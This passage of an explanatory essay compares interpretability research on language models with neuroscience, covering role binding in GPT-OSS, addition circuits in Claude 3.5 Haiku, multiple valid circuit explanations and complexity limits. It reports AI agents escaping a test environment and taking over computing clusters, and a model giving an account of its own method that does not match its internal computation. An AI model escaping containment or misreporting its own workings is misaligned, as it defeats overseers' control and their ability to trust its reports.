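new vector = old vector − W(clever ⊗ subject's adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object's adjective)

The network then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In GPT-OSS, this kind of edit has to change the vectors of many tokens, because the vectors of later tokens also contain traces of the adjective. When the task was to change a sentence's tense, edits that moved an adjective from one noun to the other worked 98% of the time. Edits that changed one number in an arithmetic problem worked 97.8% of the time. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 changed the answer from −14 to −34.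 The average across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

This is strong evidence because each edit has to produce one particular new answer. Researchers have not yet done the equivalent test on the locations that monkeys remember.

The edits might have changed only a word's position, without affecting grammar. To check, McCoy and colleagues made pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two positions but between different grammatical roles. In one pair, both edits moved "popular" from the fifth position to the eighth. If GPT-OSS stored only word order, either edit should have worked on either sentence. In sentences with phrases like "behind the tutor", the edit made for the other sentence worked at most 7% of the time. In some sentences with clauses like "who advises the ambassador", it worked up to 61% of the time. The model therefore seems to represent a mixture of grammar and word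 order.

### How close these are to symbols

A network could also have learned a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues built such a network and confirmed that the formula could fit it, but the formula failed on any pairing left out of the fitting. In real networks, it usually succeeded on left-out pairings. In a preliminary check on GPT-OSS with two new pairings at a time, accuracy was at least 94% for five of the six tasks. For arithmetic it was 43%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing which of the two items goes where. The evidence for reusable number symbols is therefore weak, though the low accuracy may be partly because there are only ten digits to learn from.

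The evidence that language models represent words as symbols is fairly strong. The same vector for "clever" is used in every role, as a symbol would be. The discreteness of the items is weaker evidence, because text is already divided into tokens when it reaches the model. The match to a symbol system is also only approximate, since about one edit in ten failed. McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks closely approximate symbol systems but don't fully become them, a view Smolensky has held since 1988.

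Such structure doesn't guarantee compositional generalization either. Networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appears only as the subject often make mistakes when it is the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce orderly vectors only for combinations that appear in the training data.

All the tasks in the study were fully systematic, meaning that a short conventional program could do them without error, which isn't true of most everyday language. The researchers also supplied the roles, in GPT-OSS's case by writing rules that labelled each word with its role in the task, and the formula used those labels. The formula therefore describes how the network represents the fact that "clever" belongs with the doctor, but not how the network determines this. It also doesn't explain how GPT-OSS gets from the vectors to the answer, because GPT-OSS still performed that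 step itself.

### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

To find a procedure, researchers have to trace the steps between input and output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Each neuron in the model tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others, then tested the result by changing features in the original model.

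When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, two main pathways work in parallel:

| Pathway | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither pathway could find this answer alone. The last-digit pathway uses what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also know, but nothing in this account corresponds to carrying a 1 into the next column.

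The model uses the same table even when the text contains no written sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for "6 plus 9" was active. When the team replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This is close to the ideal test of changing a calculator's carried digit.

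The table is therefore a reusable part of an algorithm. There is no evidence that it belongs to a program in the strict sense, because the procedure is in the connections between features.

These findings have large caveats. The substitute only approximates the original model, and the researchers chose the features' labels themselves. They say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

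### What the model says about its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match the pathways the researchers found. The same pathways were active when the model produced 95 in this conversation, so it hadn't switched methods.

They attribute this to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but it learned to add only by being rewarded for correct predictions. Its explanation may therefore reflect how the people who wrote the training text explain addition more than how the model itself adds.

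A description in words is thus poor evidence that a system runs the program it describes. Someone who relied on the model's explanation would have concluded that it used digits in columns and a carrying rule. But the model gave its answer before explaining it. If it had written out the columns first, the written digits could have become part of the calculation, because a language model uses its earlier output to produce the next word. Even then, researchers would need to change a digit and see whether the answer changed accordingly.

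### Many explanations for one tiny network

Even when a description passes such tests, other descriptions may pass them equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for these alternatives in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

Their main example was a network that computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this:

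| Inputs A, B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 when only the first is true. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 when either is true. Their outputs always match, but they use different intermediate steps, so anyone who looked inside should be able to tell them apart.

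The network had two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output. Méloux and colleagues deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination, and in 85 cases the remaining circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, such as "A or B". On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that fitted its activity, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

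They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. To test a set of neurons, they ran the network on one input, replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different matches between algorithm and neurons.

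Some of the 45,000 explanations presumably differ in trivial ways, such as by one unnecessary connection. The more worrying result is that two different algorithms passed the same intervention test, since interventions are supposed to establish which algorithm a network uses.

When the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the deletion method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to four tasks. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for a great many tasks. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

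### Does the problem affect language models?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar results in the language model GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used a standard test in which the model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". They found one circuit, then searched for another while penalising any connection that was in the first. Each circuit used about 4% of GPT-2's connections and chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96.

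These circuits had to work with the rest of the network switched off, which never happens in normal use. A search through tens of thousands of connections might therefore assemble a circuit that can do the task, rather than find the one that usually does it. Chen and colleagues instead think that the network has many overlapping mechanisms and that each circuit is a valid but partial view of them.

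Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested language models on questions that required two steps, such as identifying Simba as the hero of *The Lion King* before answering Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had when the model was asked only about the first step, leaving the rest of the network running. In 28 cases across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, to the correct one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the change alone. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some of the data.

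In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Differences between circuits may therefore come largely from the search method, which has to choose between connections that do the same job. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits it found were not interchangeable. How similar circuits are also depends on the units they are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons varied from one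 example of a task to the next.

### When several explanations can be true

Several explanations of the same network are not a problem if they are compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so there is always more than one. For example, "it adds the numbers" and "it combines a rough sum with a last digit" are both true of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition.

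In other cases, each explanation is only part of the truth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network in which two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Either neuron can do the job alone, so there are two equally small circuits, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't decide between them. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0 in the intact network, the output stays at 1 because of B, which rules out the explanation that only A matters. The same test on B rules out the explanation that only B matters, so the correct description includes both neurons.

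Further tests won't always narrow the possible explanations to one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an algorithm can recover a valid simplified description of a network's causes and effects, but only under certain assumptions, including that many of the network's units do similar things. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary, since several could be equally useful for predicting and controlling a network. That is a reasonable position for an engineer, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a network runs a particular algorithm, because even if that algorithm fits perfectly, a different one could fit just as well.

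McCoy and colleagues avoid part of this problem by making a broader claim. They accept that a formula with roles counted from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left. Their formula also covers the other main ways of binding vectors as special cases, including the circular convolution used in the vector version of Lisp. The formula's success is good evidence that networks learn to bind items to roles, but it can't show which binding method they use.

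## How far understanding a brain resembles understanding an artificial network

Many different circuits can do the same job in a language model, as they can among the neurons that control a lobster's stomach. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) treats understanding brains and artificial networks as a single problem, which researchers should study at all three of Marr's levels. If this view is right, the history of neuroscience is evidence about the prospects of mechanistic interpretability, but people draw opposite conclusions from that history.

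The hopeful argument goes like this:

1. Brains contain structure that people can understand, such as the fly's compass.
2. Trained artificial networks resemble brains in the ways that produce such structure.
3. So trained networks contain structure that people can understand.

The pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. Neuroscientists have studied brains for decades and still can't explain most behaviour.
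2. The obstacles that stopped them also apply to artificial networks.
3. So interpretability research will fail.

The hopeful argument holds only if brains and artificial networks form structure for similar reasons, and the pessimistic one only if they are hard to study for similar reasons.

### Does structure in brains predict structure in networks?

Some brain circuits clearly have structure that people can understand, but the best-understood ones are not representative. The fly's compass is a specialised circuit whose shape theorists had predicted, so its clear structure is weak evidence that the rest of the fly's brain is as easy to understand, and even weaker evidence that a language model is.

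Some evidence suggests that brains and artificial networks form structure for similar reasons. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) point out in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that recurrent networks trained to keep track of their position develop the same kind of attractor as the fly's compass and the mammalian entorhinal cortex, without anyone building it in. Architecture matters too. When the task is to remember arbitrary sequences, ordinary recurrent networks develop a separate slot for each item, much like the rank subspaces in monkeys, while networks with an external memory develop something closer to the navigation system around the hippocampus. The resemblance therefore depends on both task and architecture, and a transformer trained on text differs from a fly's brain in both.

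A network can also miss simple structure in its training data. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes models trained on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. The models predicted orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests that they hadn't learned the laws. The paper compares this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements well from a false theory.

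A different argument for structure doesn't rely on brains at all. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, asks what a capable agent must have inside it. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but their definition allowed trivial models. On a simple task, an agent may succeed by always taking the same action, without predicting anything. Nayebi describes a stronger result from 2025 by Richens and colleagues. If an agent performs well enough on every goal in a rich set of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of

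P(s′ | s, a)

This is the probability that the world will move to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The theorem applies to agents that can observe the whole state of their environment and that don't choose actions at random.

The theorem is a good reason to expect capable agents to contain knowledge of how their world works. But it doesn't guarantee symbols or a short algorithm, because the estimate could be spread across millions of weights in a form that nobody can read. Direct evidence from trained networks, such as the edits that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, is more convincing than the theorem or the comparison with brains.

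### Could brains and machines obey the same laws?

Nina Miolane, who directs the Geometric Intelligence Lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues in *Universality of geometric computation in brains, machines* (The Transmitter, 2026) that safe AI requires scientific laws that predict what a system will do. She also argues that evidence from the brain suggests such laws exist.

In The Long Now Podcast (2026), Miolane says her lab is looking for equations that describe how both brains and machines operate. To show why they are needed, she cites an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and took control of computing clusters at Hugging Face, a large library of AI models. Miolane supports tighter containment but says that it only prepares people to react. Engineers can calculate in advance what loads a bridge will bear,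 so they don't rely on watching it closely to keep it standing.

The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* describes a theory that uses four geometric properties of a neural system's activity to predict how well the system will generalise. These properties include the activity's number of dimensions and its correlation with the environment. The predictions held in two types of artificial network and in recordings from rats and monkeys.

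The same theory shows why a shared law might not reveal an algorithm. The four properties can trade off against each other, so two very different neural codes can generalise equally well for different reasons. This may not matter for Miolane's purpose, since an engineer can calculate a bridge's strength without knowing who designed it or why. But the engineer knows roughly what traffic will cross the bridge, whereas a law for AI would have to hold for inputs and situations unlike any that researchers have tested.

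### What artificial networks make easier

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the advantages of studying artificial networks. Many of his examples come from InceptionV1, a network that recognises images.

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network without noise while it processes millions of inputs, and return to the same units later. Neuroscientists who study monkeys usually record a few dozen or a few hundred neurons at a time and have to guess what the others are doing. Complete recordings solve this problem but, as with the microprocessor, they don't show what the activity is for.

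In an artificial network, researchers can see the strength of every connection, including whether it excites or inhibits. The wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly lack much of this information. Olah says researchers can read algorithms off the weights. That works for some small circuits, but a language model has billions of weights.

Image networks are also simpler than their size suggests, because they use copies of the same detector at every place in a picture. Olah estimates that the early stages of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the human primary visual cortex. Researchers can study each one individually in InceptionV1. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but they still have far too many neurons to study one by one.

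Suppose a neuron in an artificial network responds to pictures of dogs' heads. It might detect the whole head, only an ear, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. To find out, researchers start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to make the neuron more active. If a complete head appears, the neuron responds to more than an ear. This helps separate causes from correlations, although the image also depends on the rules researchers use to keep it looking natural. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by optimising images for an artificial network that predicts a real neuron's responses. Olah doubts that this works as well, because part of the image may raise the predicted response without affecting the real neuron.

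Researchers can also switch off any unit in an artificial network, set it to any value or rewrite its connections. One team rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and spliced it into the original. In brains, the closest equivalent is optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered neurons. A brain can gradually learn to compensate for a part that researchers have switched off, which complicated the research on monkeys' decisions. An artificial network can't do this if its weights stay fixed, but its other parts may already be able to do the same job, so the missing part can still seem unimportant.

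Finally, any number of laboratories can study the same artificial network. Everyone who uses InceptionV1, for example, can find the same car-detecting unit and build on earlier work. No two flies have identical wiring, and a simulated compass tuned to one fly's wiring failed with another's. The advantage of a shared network largely disappears when a company trains a new model, because its weights will be different. Researchers can train many copies of a small network to check that a result recurs, but doing so with a large language model would be extremely expensive.

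(Olah adds an ethical advantage, since this work doesn't harm animals. He also thinks it is worth asking at what point artificial networks might themselves deserve moral consideration.)

None of these advantages provides a theory of what the network is doing. He et al. (2024) use deception as an example. Before looking for the units involved in lying, researchers need to define lying for an AI system and ask what purpose it serves in the system's behaviour. These questions belong to Marr's computational level. He et al. wrote that interpretability research had neglected such questions and had mostly studied which parts do what.

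### What brains make easier

Within a species, brain regions such as the ventral premotor cortex of monkeys are in much the same place in every animal, so two laboratories can compare results from a region even though they study different neurons. In an artificial network, a neuron's position within its layer usually means nothing, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes.

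Whittington and Dorrell call this a symmetry, meaning a change to the neurons that leaves the algorithm the same. There are two others. Researchers can often double a neuron's activity and halve the strength of its outgoing connections. They can also replace two neurons that each carry one variable with two that each carry a mixture of both, and adjust their outgoing connections to undo the mixing. Because of these symmetries, knowing the algorithm doesn't tell you what any single neuron will do.

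Whittington and Dorrell argue that two facts about biology break the symmetries: neurons can't fire at negative rates, and spikes use energy. Some versions of a network therefore use more energy than others, which favours those in which each neuron represents a single variable.

Suppose two neurons have to carry temperature (t) and brightness (b), which vary independently between −1 and 1. Each neuron could carry one variable:

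separate: r₁ = t + 1, r₂ = b + 1

Or each could carry a mixture:

mixed: r₁ = (t + b)/√2 + √2, r₂ = (t − b)/√2 + √2

The constants at the end keep the firing rates r₁ and r₂ from going below zero. The mixed neurons need a larger constant because both variables can lower the same neuron's firing rate at once.

| Conditions | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and bright (1, 1) | 2.0 and 2.0 | 2.8 and 1.4 |
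| Hot and dark (1, −1) | 2.0 and 0.0 | 1.4 and 2.8 |
| Cold and bright (−1, 1) | 0.0 and 2.0 | 1.4 and 0.0 |
| Cold and dark (−1, −1) | 0.0 and 0.0 | 0.0 and 1.4 |
| Average total | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Both versions carry the same information, but the mixed one uses about 40% more spikes. The need to save energy should therefore favor separate neurons, which are also much easier for researchers to interpret.

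This conclusion depends on which combinations of temperature and brightness occur. Whittington and Dorrell say the range of inputs has to be sufficiently "square", as it is here because all four corners occur. If temperature and brightness were never extreme at the same time, the mixed neurons would need a smaller constant and could be more efficient. The same reasoning helps explain when the slots in monkeys' working memory lie at right angles.

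Long axons also take up space and use energy, so neurons with similar functions should end up close together. When researchers penalise long connections in artificial networks, the networks develop maps like those in the visual cortex.

The need to save energy may also reduce the number of algorithms that fit a network. Whittington and Dorrell describe a version of XOR with a third input that differs between the two answers. A small network uses two neurons to read the third input when the difference is large, but when it is small, the network solves the original XOR problem with four neurons, one for each combination of the original two inputs. They show that the need to save energy can explain this change, and that the activity of single neurons clearly shows which method the network is using. This is encouraging after the tiny XOR network with more than 45,000 explanations, although a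 network with so few possible solutions is a very easy case.

Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Their best evidence comes from navigation and memory, and they accept that researchers often don't know what the task is in vision. Brains also often mix variables, as the overlapping rank subspaces in monkeys show.

Part of the argument applies to artificial networks, since many have units whose outputs can't be negative, and training often penalises large weights. It applies less well to the vectors that pass between the layers of a language model, because their numbers can be negative. The tools that researchers use to split these vectors into readable features usually require the features to be non-negative and mostly inactive, as brains already do. But these constraints apply to a substitute for the model, so the features may be easier to read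 than the model itself.

### How many experiments would it take?

The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the tools of neuroscience along with their weaknesses, including how many experiments they might need.

*An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) describes an imaginary neuroscientist with ideal equipment, who has an animal's complete connectome and can silence any set of its neurons. She wants to find the smallest set that can produce a certain behaviour when all the other neurons are silent. With n neurons, there are 2ⁿ possible sets. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which gives about 8 × 10⁹⁰ sets, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

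Ramaswamy proved that, unless P = NP, no method can avoid testing every set and still be fast for every possible circuit. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists think that some problems in NP have no fast solution. Ramaswamy's proof shows how to turn any case of one of these hard problems into a neural circuit, so a fast way to analyse every circuit would also solve the hard problem quickly.

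Ramaswamy concludes that the number of experiments must grow exponentially. Assuming that P and NP differ rules out only polynomial growth, and the stronger conclusion needs a stronger assumption. Either way, a person has about 86 billion neurons and lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, so at one experiment per second, nobody could test even single neurons one by one. Researchers can avoid this limit with artificial networks, which don't die and can be run as many copies at once, but no number of copies can keep up with exponential growth.

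In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved similar results for a basic type of artificial network that also forms part of transformers. It is hard to find a small circuit that reproduces the network's answer to even one input, including when the network is shallow. Even getting close to the smallest circuit is hard. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is probably harder still. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, the same team calls it "folklore" that full access to artificial networks is a shortcut to understanding them.

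These are worst-case results, so any fast method will fail on some circuits, but it may still work on the ones that evolution or training produces. Sudoku is hard in the same sense if the grid can be any size, but a computer solves an ordinary newspaper puzzle almost instantly. *Trading places* therefore goes too far when it calls the barriers "insurmountable".

It is unclear whether real networks are as easy to solve as newspaper puzzles or as hard as the worst case. Ramaswamy notes that the provably hard circuits look rather simple, so complicated ones may be no easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the mixed results of current methods are evidence against real networks having a structure that makes them easy to analyze. But researchers explained the fly's compass without testing every set of neurons, because they could use a theory to choose a few experiments. The proofs only rule out a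 fast method that works for all circuits, so one may still exist for circuits that fit a good theory.

The difficulty also depends on the question. Adolfi and colleagues identified an easier but still useful task, which is to find a circuit that is enough for the behaviour and one neuron in it that the circuit can't do without. A researcher could switch off neurons one at a time until the behaviour fails. The neurons still on just before the failure form the circuit, and the last one switched off is the critical neuron. For 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests.

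A circuit found in this way may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why some popular automated methods, which also remove one part at a time, often find circuits that work but are larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead aims for automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. So researchers may be able to answer many specific questions about a network even if no general method can find the smallest circuit for every behaviour.

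### Edits that work in the wrong place

If changing the activity of certain neurons changes a behaviour, researchers usually conclude that those neurons are responsible for it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports a case in which this conclusion fails.

Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. They tested it on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had used decoders to choose the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had found that shifting the activity of these heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that shifting 16 random heads in the same way had much less effect. By the usual standards of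 neuroscience, this would be good evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness.

They then used training to find the best edit at any set of heads. The best edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the model to be truthful without restricting the changes to particular heads. But the best edits at random heads often worked just as well. The team also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough. None of the five had stood out in the decoding test.

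An edit can evidently control a behaviour even when the edited part isn't specially responsible for it. Someone who taps into a radio station's cable can replace the programme from any point along it, so their success doesn't show where the studio is. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly notes that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited part was necessary, or that it was the best place to make the change.

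This matters for brains too. Histed and Miller's electric current changed the order in which monkeys looked at remembered locations, which shows that the stimulated area can influence the order, but not that it stores it. Silencing neurons is less likely to mislead in this way because it doesn't add a new signal, though the brain may compensate for the loss.

McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS are less vulnerable to this objection, because the researchers calculated each edit from a formula instead of searching for a change that would produce the desired answer. Their claim was also about how the model binds words to roles, not where.

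### Summaries that fail on new data

Neuroscientists often reduce the activity of many neurons to the few patterns that vary most, as Churchland and colleagues did with the motor cortex. Both *Trading places* and Adolfi and colleagues discuss experiments on artificial networks in which simplified descriptions reproduced a model's behaviour on familiar data but failed on new kinds of data.

Suppose a network's activity varies in three directions, and the third matters only when a sentence has one clause nested inside another. If a researcher tests only sentences without nested clauses, activity in the third direction will barely change. A summary that omits this direction will be accurate for those sentences but fail on sentences with nested clauses.

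Experiments on animals may be especially vulnerable, because they usually involve a few highly practised tasks in a laboratory. Summaries of neural activity can also hide real differences. Whittington and Dorrell point out that grid cells and place cells look very similar when researchers reduce their activity to a few dimensions, though the single cells behave quite differently and probably serve different functions. Other analyses do separate them, so relying on a single summary is risky.

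Predicting behaviour well doesn't solve the problem either. Serre and Pavlick discuss Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. Critics found that it sometimes predicted accurately without information about the task by relying on patterns in the sequence of choices, which isn't how people make decisions.

*Trading places* suggests that a causal explanation is a prediction that still holds after an intervention. For example, the drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and can also cause headaches. A computer might use the headaches to predict which patients will improve. But treating a headache with a painkiller wouldn't bring the Parkinson's symptoms back, so the headache isn't part of the mechanism. Researchers can run such tests on an artificial network in seconds, including on completely new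 inputs, so they should catch misleading summaries of networks more often than of brains.

### Will interpretability fail as neuroscience has?

Researchers have explained the fly's compass and can predict much of its feeding behaviour, but nobody can explain a whole brain, even a worm's. The premise of the pessimistic argument is therefore only partly true. For most of its history, neuroscience also lacked the complete recordings and precise interventions that interpretability researchers now routinely have.

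Some obstacles carry over to artificial networks. Even with perfect equipment, researchers would still face redundant circuits, misleading edits and a vast number of possible circuits. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that circuit searches usually assume each part performs only one operation. At the scale of large language models, these searches tend to find only algorithms researchers have specified in advance. Researchers who lack the right hypothesis may therefore miss the algorithm even though they can see every part that carries it out.

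Whether this counts as failure depends on the goal. A complete account of what a large model does may well be out of reach, but researchers can clearly reliably answer narrow questions, such as whether a model binds adjectives to nouns.

Interpretability may also help neuroscientists choose what to test. Serre and Pavlick describe a language model that, when given "good", responds with "bad" if one vector is added to its activity and with the Spanish "bueno" if another is added. If people's concepts are organised in a similar way, researchers should be able to recover such relationships by adding and subtracting patterns of brain activity.

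The cases differ in how much they can contribute to the study of artificial networks:

| Case | Structure found | Type of evidence | Intervention | What carries over to artificial networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly's compass | Ring attractor and vector addition | Imaging, wiring and precise predictions | Lasers moved the bump, and altered inputs caused predicted errors | Networks trained to track position develop similar attractors |
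| Human shapes and sequences | Short descriptions that predict difficulty | Errors and magnetic brain recordings | None on the proposed code | A way to predict errors, but not the internal format |
| Monkeys that reorder a list | A subspace for each rank and a two-step swap | Recordings and errors | Stimulation of a related area changed the order | The formula for binding items to roles |
| Monkeys that draw | Reusable patterns for strokes | Recordings and drawings of new figures | None | Tests for invariance, categories and recombination |
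| Memory in Purkinje cells | A learned interval, perhaps stored inside the cell | Recordings during direct stimulation | Altered pulses, and drugs that blocked receptors | Little, because artificial units have no internal chemistry |
| Reaching movements | Rotating activity | Recordings averaged over many reaches | None on the rotation itself | Methods for studying the dynamics of recurrent networks |
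| Crab and lobster rhythm | The same firing order from many different settings | Simulations and recordings | Mostly changes to simulated circuits | A warning that similar behaviour can hide different mechanisms |
| Worm's nervous system | A map of signals that the wiring predicts poorly | Stimulation and imaging | Light activated one neuron at a time | A reason to measure signals as well as connections |
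| Language models | Words bound to roles, and parallel pathways for addition | Fitted formulas and traced features | Edits produced specific new answers | Direct evidence, though mostly from a few models and simple tasks |
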